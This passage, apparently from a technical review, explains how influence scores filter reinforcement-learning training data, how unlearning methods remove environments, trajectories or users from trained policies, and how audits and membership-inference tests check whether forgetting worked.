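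Liu and colleagues take the gradient of $f$ after the last update and carry it backwards through the updates. This scores all the records in a single backward pass, whereas following a separate displacement for each record would take far too much computation.

### How well the scores match retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on the walking robots Ant and HalfCheetah. They summed the scores within groups of 4,096 records and compared each sum with the effect of removing that group and retraining over two rounds. In FrozenLake they removed single records. The table shows the correlations between the scores and the retraining results, with standard errors over repeated runs.

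| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 | not reported |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| RL-IF, optimisation term only | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.46 ± 0.16 |
| RL-IF, both terms | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on the robots, but its scores still predicted the effects of retraining poorly. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation. If scores and true effects are both normally distributed, the group with the worse score in a pair also has the worse true effect about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

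Such scores can still be useful for filtering. Under the same assumption, about 64% of the worst-scored tenth would actually be worse than average, and the group's mean would be worse by about a third of a standard deviation. The filter would also discard many good records, but a small average advantage can build up over thousands of records and hundreds of rounds.

The same accuracy is of little use to an investigator who wants to know whether one near-collision taught a car to brake late. Accuracy may be even lower for single records, because the robot figures come from large groups of records. With the settings Liu and colleagues list for the two robots, 4,096 records is all the agent collects in a round.

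Some of the disagreement comes from the retraining results, which remain noisy even after averaging. In a separate test that kept the later data fixed, RL-IF scores correlated highly with retraining results over up to five rounds, while TracIn scores correlated highly over only one. RL-IF therefore seems to predict the effects of retraining much better when the later data is kept fixed than when the agent collects it again.

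The choice of optimiser may also affect the accuracy of the scores. RL-IF assumes plain gradient descent, but the two robots were trained with Adam, which rescales each step. In supervised training, Deng and colleagues found that accounting for AdamW, a close relative of Adam, made similar scores more accurate. They also derived a formula that estimates the size of each score's error without retraining, and its estimates correlated with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89. Developers could use such estimates to decide which scores to ignore, but the formula would first need testing in reinforcement learning.

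### Is the sampling effect small?

Adding the sampling term made no visible difference on the two robots, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimisation term alone is often enough. If this held generally, developers could estimate influence from stored data and mostly ignore how the agent would have behaved differently, but the evidence is limited.

The experiment ran for only two rounds, too few for small effects to compound. Suppose each round has ten updates, $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.02. After one round, 35% of the original displacement remains if the sampling term is ignored and 48% if it is included. After five rounds, the figures are 0.5% and 2.5%, so ignoring the sampling term misses four fifths of the remaining displacement.

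The tested version of the term is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues replace the probability of a whole record with the probability of its action in its state, which leaves out how a changed policy reaches different states. For example, a car that turns left where it used to go straight ends up on a different road. This change in states may be the larger part of the sampling effect. The identical correlations show that the simplified term did not improve the predictions, but not that newly collected data make no difference. A more direct test would remove the same records, retrain once with the stored later data and once with new data, and compare the resulting policies.

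Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap. Over $H$ later rounds, the sampling effect changes the combined effect of the updates by at most a fraction

$$e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha} - 1$$

of a bound on the optimisation effect. The constant $\alpha$ grows with the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the sensitivity of the data to the policy. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the limit is 11% after one round and 75% after 100.

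The proof assumes smooth losses and a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds since the removal. It also requires the product of the learning rate, the number of updates in the first round after the removal, and the curvature of the loss to be below 1. For Ant, this product is at least 4.8. The listed settings are a learning rate of 0.0001 and 20 passes over each buffer, which means at least 20 updates per round, and the measured curvature is about 2,400. The theorem therefore does not explain why the term made no difference for Ant.

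In FrozenLake, where the sampling term did help, RL-IF without that term did no better than TracIn. Small learning steps probably reduce the sampling effect over short periods, as Rege proved for a bandit, but it is still unknown how quickly the effect grows over a full training run.

### Filtering over several rounds

RINSE is the filtering method built on RL-IF. It uses only the optimisation term and works in windows of up to five rounds:

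1. Train normally, and end the window early if the average return falls.
2. Score every record in the window by its effect on the policy at the end.
3. Discard the worst of the negatively scored records, usually a tenth of them.
4. Return to the policy from the start of the window and train again on the remaining records.

The second pass replays stored data, so the agent needs no new rollouts. However, some of the records come from policies that the filtered run would never have produced. An additional penalty limits how far the policy can move in each round of this pass.

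Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with ordinary PPO and one-round filtering on six tasks, with three seeds each. The table shows each method's highest average return and the time RINSE took to reach PPO's performance, as a percentage of PPO's time.

| Task | PPO | One-round filtering | RINSE | Time for RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 734 | 862 | 1,643 | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,317 | 1,438 | 1,470 | 64% |
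| LunarLander | 99 | 195 | 195 | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 48 | 111 | 146 | 68% |
| Hopper | 365 | 404 | 431 | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 116% |

RINSE needed on average 42.8% fewer rollouts than PPO to reach the same performance. The time saving was smaller because scoring and the second pass made each round take 62% to 128% longer. On a real robot, where every rollout takes time and risks damage, needing fewer rollouts would matter more than the extra computation, but none of these tests used a real robot.

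The gain in Ant is the most striking but also the least certain, with a standard error of 409. Some of that gain comes from the rule for ending a window early. When Liu and colleagues fixed the window length, training in Ant and BipedalWalker became slow and erratic. Higher returns alone therefore do not confirm that the influence scores were accurate.

In Ant and HalfCheetah, the benefit of looking further ahead levelled off at windows of four or five rounds, and the longest windows sometimes made the selection slightly worse. Similarly, when Deng and colleagues selected data for supervised training, scores calculated over a small or moderate number of future steps often worked as well as scores for the whole run, or better, because errors build up over longer periods. Discarding too much was also a problem in HalfCheetah, where removing half or all of the negatively scored records led to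 lower final returns than removing none.

### Language models

Researchers have also applied these methods to language models, where an experience is usually a prompt with the model's response. When training a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text, Hu and colleagues cut the total running time to about a quarter by discarding roughly half the data in each round. Liu and colleagues report that RINSE was more than twice as fast as one-round filtering on a similar task, but they let the one-round method discard far less data than Hu and colleagues had, which probably slowed it down. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) score a model's reasoning by whether training on it would change the model in the same direction as training on worked solutions that people prefer. Dropping the negatively scored responses significantly improved results in 36 of 45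 comparisons. Among responses with correct answers, the dropped ones more often contained faulty or nonsensical reasoning, which a reward for the final answer would have missed. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) choose which prompts to train on, using responses that the model generated before training began. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the number of training steps by a factor of 2.66 while using a tenth of the prompts at each stage.

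## How can an experience be removed from a trained policy without full retraining?

Filtering helps only during training, or when a developer is willing to train again. If the policy is already trained, the simplest remedy is to delete the unwanted experiences and continue training briefly on the rest. This usually changes little, because the policy already fits the retained data. Gong and colleagues trained simulated robots this way for another 10,000 steps, 1% of a full run. Their audit still classified 49% to 74% of the deleted trajectories, depending on the robot, as part of the training data.

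Many unlearning methods train the policy to perform worse, or to give lower value estimates, in the situations that the unwanted data cover. They add a second objective to protect its behaviour elsewhere. *UBA-ORL* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit unlearning, classifies the two best-known of these methods as approximate.

### Forgetting a whole environment

Ye and colleagues start with an agent that has trained in several environments, such as 20 small mazes, and has to forget one. They treat the entire environment as the forget set because the owner of a building, for example, may withdraw permission to use it without knowing which recorded steps came from there.

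Their first method has two steps. The agent first wanders through the environment, choosing actions at random. A trained agent would head straight for the goal and visit too few states. The developer then fine-tunes the agent's value network with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{s\in S_u}\big[\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s)\rVert_\infty\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s\notin S_u}\big[\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s)-Q_{\pi}(s)\rVert_\infty\big]$$

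where $S_u$ contains the states of the environment to forget, $\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi'$ the edited one. The notation $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ means the largest absolute value over all actions. The first term pushes the action values in the forgotten environment towards zero, and the second keeps the values elsewhere close to the original ones. Since there are too many other states to check, the developer computes the second term on a sample of them.

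The first term makes the agent choose worse actions only indirectly, when the differences between the actions' values become so small that their order changes. If it halved every value, the best action would still have the highest one.

In the maze tests, the agent's average route through the forgotten maze grew from 19.3 to 55.8 steps, and its return fell from −44 to −273.5. Its performance hardly changed in most of the other mazes but shifted noticeably in two. Ye and colleagues call these shifts over-unlearning and attribute them to the similarity between environments.

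An agent retrained without the maze still found its way through it almost as well as the original agent, because the other mazes had taught it to avoid obstacles and take short routes. The edited agent is therefore much worse in that maze than an agent that never saw it, which makes it doubtful that worse performance is the right goal.

### Fine-tuning in a false copy

The second method leaves the loss alone and changes the environment. The developer builds a copy of the maze with false obstacles or a moved target, and the agent continues learning there. A second learning program chooses the changes. After each round of the agent's training, that program receives the reward

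$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda_1\,\Delta(\pi_i\,\Vert\,\pi') + \lambda_2 \sum_{s\notin S_u}\sum_a \pi_i(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy in round $i$. The first part measures how much the agent's action probabilities in the maze have changed, and the second measures the reward the agent collects elsewhere. The program therefore learns to make changes that disrupt the agent's behaviour only in the maze.

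This caused less disruption in the two affected mazes, probably because the agent was learning a consistent, though false, layout. The first method took 18.8 seconds and the second 20.2, about a tenth of the 198.6 seconds needed for retraining. Both also used only about a tenth of the recorded steps.

Ye and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated home, a 3D maze and a film recommender. In the recommender, where each user counted as an environment, accuracy for the forgotten user fell from 92.1% to 68.6% with the first method and to 64.4% with the second, while accuracy for the other users changed by no more than one percentage point. In a simulated aircraft landing, the number of collisions tripled after either method. Unlearning is therefore riskier for an aircraft, which must not land at a forgotten airfield, than for a recommender, where the forgotten user only gets poor suggestions.

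If the environment is no longer available, the developer can use stored steps, provided the log shows which environment each step came from. The second method would then have to alter the recorded states and rewards. Ye and colleagues also adapted the loss to a single trajectory by lowering the values of its recorded state–action pairs. In a small grid test, the agent then earned less along that trajectory and still did well on others.

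### Trajectories in a fixed dataset

TrajDeleter, the method of Gong and colleagues, removes trajectories from agents that have learned from a fixed dataset. In its first phase, called forgetting, it trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_r,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s,a)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_f,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s,a)\big]$$

where $D_r$ is the retain set, $D_f$ is the forget set and $\lambda$ balances the two. In states from retained trajectories, better-than-average actions become more likely. In states from forgotten trajectories, they become less likely. If the junction car had to forget a drive in which it braked correctly, for example, this phase would make braking less likely there, even if a hundred retained drives also showed braking.

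The second phase, convergence training, uses only retained data. It continues to improve the policy while adjusting the value network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_r}\big[\lVert Q^{\pi'}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\rVert_2\big]$$

so that the edited policy's values return to those of the original policy $\pi$ on the retained data.

Both phases still depend on the forgotten data to some extent. During forgetting, the value network trains on the whole dataset, including the rewards in the forget set, because it has to estimate which actions to discourage. Convergence training then uses the original value network, which learned from the forgotten trajectories, as its standard. In the earlier example of a three-step route to a reward, the original value of the first state depends on all three records, so restoring that value would also restore part of what was learned from a deleted record.

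Gong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots that hop, run or walk, with six offline learning algorithms. They removed 1% or 5% of the data, using 8,000 forgetting steps and 2,000 convergence steps. The edits took just over three minutes, about 1.5% of the time retraining takes. The table shows the percentage of deleted trajectories that their audit still judged to be training data, averaged over the 1% and 5% removals.

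| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Continued training on retained data | 73.8 | 49.2 | 60.1 |
| Continued training with random rewards on the forget set | 51.6 | 27.7 | 33.2 |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The TrajDeleter paper reports that its method removed an average of 94.8% of the targeted trajectories, although the figures for the three robots average 94.2%. It reports average differences in return between edited and retrained agents of 2.2%, 0.9% and 1.6% for the three robots, but some individual cases differed more. After the removal of 1% of the walking robot's data, edited agents trained with an algorithm called BEAR had an average return of 2,265, compared with 3,181 for retrained agents.

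Nearly all the failures came from one algorithm, PLAS-P. For the hopping and walking robots, the audit still found 41% to 61% of the deleted trajectories after the edit. The edit probably failed, because the audit found at most 4.3% of the deleted trajectories in retrained PLAS-P agents for these robots. Gong and colleagues instead suspect that the audit was wrong, because it often misses training data in PLAS-P agents, but that error would make remembered trajectories look forgotten.

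The number of forgetting steps matters more than $\lambda$. For the hopping robot, the audit still detected 78% of the trajectories after 2,000 steps, 52% after 4,000 and 9% after 6,000. A developer therefore needs a reliable test to decide when to stop, which retraining doesn't require because it leaves the data out.

### Why opposing objectives destabilise training

In the earlier steering example, with nine demonstrations at 0 degrees and one at 10, retraining without the outlier gives an angle $\theta$ of 0. Suppose the developer instead minimises the average loss on the nine good demonstrations minus $\lambda$ times the loss on the outlier:

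$$\tfrac12\theta^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-10)^2$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\theta = -10\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. This is −1.1 degrees for $\lambda = 0.1$ and −10 degrees for $\lambda = 0.5$. The policy moves past the retrained answer and steers in the opposite direction from the outlier. If $\lambda$ is 1 or more, there is no minimum, because the subtracted loss can push the total down without limit, and the angle keeps growing for as long as training continues.

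A neural network makes this problem worse because the same weights produce its output in many states. Gong and colleagues drew the forgotten and retained trajectories from the same source, so both sets probably contain very similar states, where one objective raises values that the other lowers. The forget set also has a disproportionate effect because the algorithm draws the same number of trajectories from each set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the algorithm uses each forgotten trajectory 99 times as often as a retained one.

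In Ye and colleagues' method, the protective term also takes effect only after some damage has occurred. The edited policy starts out identical to the original, so the protective term is initially zero and only the forgetting term changes the network. Ye and colleagues argue that each term converges separately, but they acknowledge that the two may not converge together.

Reinforcement learning has another source of instability because the value estimates change during the edit. Training adjusts the policy using the value network's estimates and adjusts the value network to fit the changing policy, so an error in either can carry over into the other.

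To measure how much damage their convergence phase repairs, Gong and colleagues left it out. Without it, the hopping robot's average return was about 1,300 lower, a loss of more than a third, and the walking robot's was 500 to 600 lower, but the running robot's was slightly higher. The share of trajectories judged removed hardly changed for any of the three, so the convergence phase mainly restores performance. The differences between robots also make it hard to predict whether an edit will destabilise a new policy.

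### Penalising an action sequence in a language-model agent

*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) uses a bounded penalty instead. The agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as household chores in a text-based simulator. In one example, an agent has learned to put an alarm clock on a desk but runs the microwave on the way to smuggle out a hidden object. Running a microwave is harmless in itself, so the developer needs to remove this sequence of actions without stopping the agent from using the microwave in other tasks.

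Their method builds on a training algorithm that has the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. They add the forbidden trajectory to the group as if the agent had just produced it, and give it a reward slightly below the worst real attempt:

$$r_f = \min_l r_l - \delta$$

Its training signal, or advantage, is then

$$\hat A_f = \max\Big(\frac{r_f-\mu}{\sigma},\,-c\Big)$$

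where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the real attempts' rewards, and $c$ caps the penalty.

Suppose four real attempts each earn a reward of 10 and the forbidden trajectory earns 9.9. If all five counted towards the average, each real attempt would receive an advantage of +0.5 and the forbidden trajectory −2. The algorithm would reinforce the real attempts, even though none was better than the others. Shi and Wang leave the forbidden trajectory out of the average, so the real attempts correctly receive zero. But $\sigma$ is then also zero, so without the cap the penalty would be unlimited.

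They tested the method on 650 cleaning tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model. Before the edit, the agent completed 91.5% of the tasks and repeated the forbidden sequence exactly in 33.9% of attempts. After the edit, task completion was 88.4% and exact repeats fell to 1.4%. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forbidden trajectories, reduced exact repeats to 0.2% but cut the success rate to 0.9%.

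Such collapses are partly due to the choice of retained data. With negative preference optimisation, another method that trains against forbidden data, the agent also almost never succeeded when the retained data came from other kinds of task. When Shi and Wang instead used examples of other ways to complete the same cleaning tasks, the agent succeeded 87.9% of the time, although it still repeated the forbidden sequence in 12% of attempts. Developers should therefore retain examples of what the policy should do in the same situations where it has to forget something.

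These results show that the agents avoided particular sequences, but not that the edit removed the influence of any training data. An agent can avoid an exact match by changing one action, so it could still run the microwave at a different moment. Shi and Wang also do not compare their agents with ones retrained without the trajectories.

Some robotics researchers also remove a behaviour without identifying the data that produced it. *VLA-Forget* (2026) edits the parts of a policy that process images, link images to language, and generate actions, because a behaviour can survive in any part left unchanged. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) changes the parameters that cause recurring failures, so the robot does not need a correction each time it runs.

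### Removing one part of what an agent observes

*Selective Amnesia* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) avoids training against the unwanted data. It keeps the recorded steps but requires that the edited policy no longer depend on a chosen "observation", meaning one component of the agent's input, such as the agent's position or the reading of a faulty sensor.

For example, a car might observe its position and a warning flag that is normally 0. At a junction, its table gives braking a value of 30 when the flag is 1 and 20 when it is 0. The method then works as follows:

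1. **Overwrite the value.** Wherever the flag has changed, replace the value with the one for the normal setting. Braking at the junction drops from 30 to 20.
2. **Work backwards.** Recalculate the values of the earlier steps that led there. If the previous step earned 1 and the discount factor is 0.98, its value falls from 1 + 0.98 × 30 = 30.4 to 1 + 0.98 × 20 = 20.6. Repeat this back to the start of each recorded trajectory.
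3. **Choose actions again.** Use the same trajectories to find the best action in each situation, ignoring the flag.

Without the second step, the car might still take a particular route to the junction because the flag once made that route attractive.

Yang and colleagues compare the result with a policy trained from scratch without the component. The two policies agreed completely in a six-position corridor where the agent must fetch a key, and in a 3 × 3 grid. In a larger grid beside a cliff, they agreed on an average of 86% of the observations tested. All these agents use small tables. Yang and colleagues claim that the method also covers neural networks, but they report no experiments with them, and they call the removal provable without giving a proof. In a network, overwriting one value would also change others, so the backward calculation would no longer be exact.

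### Returning to an earlier version

A developer who has saved older versions of the policy can retrain from one of them instead of editing the current policy. In the method Pathak and Krishna describe for their household robot, the developer loads the version from just before the removed user's first session and repeats all later sessions except that user's, in the same order and with the same random seeds. The result is identical to replaying the whole run without that user. This takes little computation for a recent user but requires repeating almost the whole run for the first user.

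The replayed log still carries the removed user's influence on other people's corrections. When those corrections are nudges, Pathak and Krishna can partly adjust for this by applying each nudge to the replayed policy's action:

$$a_{\text{new}} = \pi_{\text{replay}}(s) + (a - a_{\text{robot}})$$

Suppose one user taught the robot to reach 10 cm too low, and the next user nudged it up by 4 cm. The log then records a reach 6 cm too low. If the replayed robot already reaches the right height, the adjusted record becomes a reach 4 cm too high. The second user would probably not have corrected that robot, so the adjustment can introduce an error.

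Another option is to plan for removal in advance. The robot's base policy stays fixed, and each user's sessions train a small add-on network called an adapter. To remove a user, the developer deletes that user's adapter. This takes almost no computation, but it works only if the developer kept the adapters separate from the start.

### Comparing the methods

The last row of the table lists Nguyen-Tang and Arora's method, which needs a special training algorithm but is proven to remove an experience exactly.

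| Method | What it removes | What the developer needs | Computation | Proved close to retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, lower values | An environment | The environment or labelled stored steps | 9% of retraining time | No |
| Ye and colleagues, false copy | An environment | An environment or log that can be altered | 10% of retraining time | No |
| Gong and colleagues | Trajectories | The whole stored dataset | 1.5% of retraining time | No |
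| Shi and Wang | Action sequences | The forbidden sequences and new runs | Further online training | No |
| Yang and colleagues | A component of the observation | The value table and recorded trajectories | A backward pass through each trajectory | Claimed for tables, without a printed proof |
| Pathak and Krishna, replay | One user's corrections | A saved policy and all later sessions | Depends on when the user joined | Identical to a full replay of the same log |
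| Nguyen-Tang and Arora | One user's data | A special algorithm from the start, and small tables | On average, a fraction $\rho\sqrt{\ln T}$ of retraining | Yes, exact |

In the last row, $T$ is the number of training episodes and $\rho$ limits how much one user's data can change the probabilities of the algorithm's outputs. A smaller $\rho$ reduces the computation needed for removal but can slow learning.

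The percentages come from different tasks, so they do not show which method is fastest. They also leave out the time a developer would spend choosing settings and checking the result. For example, Gong and colleagues' three minutes cover a single edit with 8,000 forgetting steps, but a developer with a new robot would first have to find the right number of steps for it.

All methods that train against unwanted data need access to those data or to the environment they came from. If a developer has already erased a person's trajectories, TrajDeleter cannot remove their influence. The developer has to keep the trajectories until the edit is finished and train on them again, which a person who has withdrawn consent may not accept.

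## What counts as forgetting, and how is it checked?

The right test for an edited policy depends on what forgetting means. Reinforcement learning researchers use two definitions, and a policy can meet one but not the other.

### Worse performance or no exposure

Ye and colleagues define forgetting an environment as performing worse in it. They base this on the common-sense idea that people find things quickly in a place they know well, but not in one they have forgotten. According to *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, also typically defines forgetting as performing worse on earlier tasks.

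Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match the usual standard, a retrained policy. They justify the difference by noting that reinforcement learning is sequential and dynamic. They also want to protect sensitive information about the environment and limit the harm from incorrect information.

Gong and colleagues use both definitions. Their formal goal follows the retraining standard, but they interpret forgetting a trajectory as performing worse in its states. They reason that an agent chooses worse actions in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. But a useful policy generalises, so it often does well in states missing from its training data, and the two definitions can then disagree.

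### Forgetting one of four junctions

Suppose the landowner at one of the junction car's four junctions withdraws permission to use the data recorded there. A car retrained without those data might still cross that junction well, because it has learned to brake and turn at the other three. This car has forgotten the junction completely by the retraining standard, but hardly at all by the performance standard.

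Ye and colleagues' retrained maze agent generalised in this way, so they considered retraining the wrong benchmark for their purpose and built another. They trained a new agent on all the data but reversed the learning objective for the unwanted maze. This took 197 seconds, about as long as ordinary retraining, and used the owner's data again.

If a car is edited to fail at the fourth of four junctions, anyone who can test it at all four can tell which one the developer removed, because the car drives badly only there. The car is also dangerous if it returns to that junction or reaches a similar one.

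Ye and colleagues discuss a related risk, that someone who knows the agent was trained to earn little reward in a place might infer its layout from the agent's bad choices. They reply that both of their methods leave some randomness in the agent's actions, and that the method using a false copy also teaches the agent a wrong layout. This could hide the layout, but it wouldn't hide which place the agent was trained to fail in.

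Privacy can still be a reason to accept worse performance. An agent that moves confidently through a building reveals where the walls and doors are, whatever data it learned from, so the owner may prefer an agent that is useless there. In the film recommender, the first method cut the average reward for the forgotten user from 41.4 to 20.0, while the average for the other users fell only from 39.9 to 38.8. The recommender's 68.6% accuracy for the forgotten user is hard to interpret, because a recommender not trained on this user's data would also get some suggestions right, and Ye and colleagues do not report how many.

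They urge extreme caution for safety-critical uses such as landing aircraft. If a car must stay away from a place, a rule against entering would serve the owner better than a policy that enters and drives badly.

### Reconstructing a place from behaviour

Ye and colleagues check their edits with environment inference, which tries to reconstruct the environment by watching the agent. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates:

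1. Generate a set of random layouts.
2. Score each layout by how well it explains the agent's behaviour, on the assumption that the agent acts well.
3. Combine parts of high-scoring layouts and make small random changes.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the best layout.

In a 5 × 5 maze, the reconstruction matched about half of the true layout before the edit and 20% after it. Ye and colleagues say they designed the inference to verify unlearning, and that it does not demonstrate what an attacker could achieve.

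Reconstructing a maze's layout from an agent's routes is a questionable way to verify that the agent has forgotten the maze. The algorithm infers the layout from sensible routes, and an agent retrained without the maze also takes sensible routes through it. That agent would probably reveal about as much as the original, so a good reconstruction does not imply that the agent learned from the maze's data. A poor reconstruction shows that the agent no longer acts sensibly in the maze, which the edit was designed to achieve. The algorithm also assumes a competent agent, so it doesn't test what an observer could learn if they knew the agent was trained to fail.

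### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference, the kind of attack that Li and colleagues ran on the cup-placing arm, can use a policy's errors to guess which records it trained on. Relying on errors works poorly in offline reinforcement learning, where Gong and colleagues found almost no difference in loss between trajectories an agent had trained on and those it had not.

Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare sequences of actions instead. Their attacker sees only how the target policy behaves:

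1. The attacker collects other trajectories and trains a "shadow" policy on some of them, so the attacker knows exactly what that policy has seen.
2. The attacker runs the shadow policy and records its actions.
3. The attacker pairs each run with a collected trajectory that starts in the same state, and labels the pair by whether the shadow policy trained on that trajectory.
4. A classifier learns to predict the label from the two action sequences. The attacker then applies it to the target policy.

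On three simulated robots, the attack was more than 84% accurate for single trajectories and more than 97% accurate for batches. Better policies were easier to attack, and Gomrokchi and colleagues argue that this is because their actions follow more predictably from their training data.

Checking an edit is harder because the forget set and the retain set usually come from the same source. In *ORL-AUDITOR*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) split single datasets in half, trained agents on each half and tried an attack of this kind. Its accuracy on test data was between 45% and 48%, no better than guessing. They suggest that the agents behaved alike because the halves were so similar.

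### Auditing with shadow agents

Du and colleagues developed ORL-Auditor for dataset owners who suspect that someone has trained an agent on their data without permission. The auditor has the dataset and can query the suspect agent but cannot inspect its internals.

1. Train 15 shadow agents on the dataset from different random starts. Also train a critic, which estimates the value of an action in a state.
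2. Show every shadow agent and the suspect agent the states of one recorded trajectory. Use the critic to value the actions they choose, which gives each agent a series of values.
3. Average the shadow agents' series, and measure how far each agent's series is from that average.
4. Test whether the suspect's distance is an outlier. If it is, conclude that the suspect did not train on this trajectory. Otherwise, conclude that it did.

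For example, if the shadow agents' distances all lie between 0.2 and 0.4, a suspect at 0.3 counts as trained on the trajectory and a suspect at 1.5 does not. The method needs many shadow agents because agents trained on identical data still differ. With nine, it more often failed to recognise agents that had trained on the data. Raising the number from 15 to 21 made little difference.

The method classified agents correctly more than 95% of the time in most settings. However, it was distinguishing agents trained on the audited dataset from agents trained on entirely different datasets, each collected by a different policy. Checking an edit requires detecting a much smaller difference, between an agent trained on a whole dataset and one trained on the same dataset minus a few trajectories.

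### A cheaper audit and its error rate

Gong and colleagues adapted this idea to unlearning in TrajAuditor, the audit they used to evaluate TrajDeleter. The developer still has the original agent, which was trained on the forget set, and can fine-tune it to make shadow agents. Gong and colleagues made five, training each for 5,000 steps instead of the million needed to train from scratch. They also made small random changes to each trajectory's states in four rounds, which gave 20 series of values per trajectory. If the edited agent's series is an outlier, the audit classifies the trajectory as forgotten. TrajAuditor took 97.8% less time than ORL-Auditor.

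They tested it on agents retrained without part of the data, so they knew the right answers. They measured:

- **Precision:** of the trajectories that the audit classified as training data, the share that really were. The average was 98.9%.
- **Recall:** of the trajectories that really were training data, the share that the audit classified correctly. The average was 80.3%.

The F1 score combines the two:

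$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Gong and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.88 for the three robots, but a recall of 80.3% means that the audit misses about one in five trajectories that the agent trained on. If a developer removed nothing and audited 100 training trajectories, the audit would report about 20 of them as forgotten. For the hopping robot trained with PLAS-P, with 1% of the data left out, the audit missed 46% of the training trajectories.

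The opposite error is rare, averaging under 3% for each robot's retrained agents. A positive result is therefore good evidence that an edit failed, but a negative result is weaker evidence that it worked. The more common error, missing a failed edit, is also worse for a person who wants their data gone.

### Why a clean audit is not proof

Correcting for the one-in-five error rate may not work, because an edit can change how often the audit misses. TrajAuditor compares value estimates, and it takes the edited agent's estimates from that agent's own value network. TrajDeleter is designed to lower values in the forgotten states, so it directly changes what the audit measures. An edit that altered only the value network could pass the audit without changing the policy's actions.

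The audit also has no example of an agent trained without the forget set, because all its shadow agents trained on it. It counts any large enough deviation from the shadow agents as forgetting, even one that retraining would never produce. It can therefore score edited agents as having forgotten more than agents that never saw the data. This happened for the hopping robot trained with the algorithm TD3PlusBC, where the audit classified 7% to 10% of the removed trajectories as training data for agents retrained without them, but none for edited agents.

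Other changes can hide training data without removing their influence. When Du and colleagues added strong random noise to a suspect agent's actions, ORL-Auditor identified the agent's training data less often, although the underlying policy had not changed.

Good generalisation can also make training data harder to detect. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies language models trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers. When training on some tasks also improved a model's performance on others, its training tasks were harder to identify. Detectors developed on models that generalised poorly were much less reliable on models that generalised well. A developer who tests an audit on a small policy that memorises its data could therefore overestimate how well the audit works on a larger policy that generalises better.

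*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of unlearning in general, found that a model's outputs can pass the usual tests while its internal representations still contain recoverable traces of the removed data. Such traces in a policy could matter if someone later trains it further or gains access to its weights.

### Comparing with several retrained policies

A stronger check compares the edited policy with several policies retrained without the forget set, each from a different random start. The developer measures the same things for every policy, such as its actions in the forgotten states, its returns and its score under a membership attack. The edited policy passes if its results fall within the normal variation among the retrained ones.

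This comparison catches edits that go too far or not far enough. It also provides a realistic target. The membership attack on the cup-placing arm scored 0.639 on average for retrained policies, and guessing would score 0.5. A developer who aimed for 0.5 would have pushed the policy past the result of retraining.

Checking for forgetting requires more than one retrained policy, because training runs vary so much. *Forgetting is Everywhere* cites work by Schaul and colleagues showing that a few updates can change an agent's preferred action in a large share of states. A developer with only one retrained policy for comparison could mistake such a difference for a trace of the removed data.

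The number of policies needed can be large. Suppose an edit is perfect, so that the edited policy is statistically just another retrained policy. On any one measurement, the chance that it falls outside the range of $k$ retrained policies is

$$\frac{2}{k+1}$$

With four retrained policies, a perfect edit would fall outside their range 40% of the time. With 19, this drops to 10%. Gong and colleagues took 200 minutes to retrain the hopping robot, so 19 runs would take about 63 hours.

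A developer could validate an unlearning method this way on a few typical forget sets before relying on it. There would be no reason to do so for every deletion request, since a single retraining run would already fulfil it. The failures with PLAS-P suggest that the method would need new validation for a different learning algorithm.

Ye and colleagues compare how often an edited agent and a retrained one choose wrong actions along a route through the forgotten maze, and they treat a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting. But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, which can also happen when there are too few measurements. *Erased, but Not Gone* recommends checking whether the remaining differences are random or structured. Small differences everywhere between the edited car and the retrained ones may be chance, but differences mainly at the removed junction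 probably result from the edit.

### Damage to similar data

A policy can pass every test on the forget set and still have lost something it should have kept, as with the edit that shifted the agent's performance in two retained mazes. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Data Duplication* that when two environments are nearly identical, removing one can make the agent perform worse in the other. A car edited to fail at one junction might therefore also fail at a similar one.

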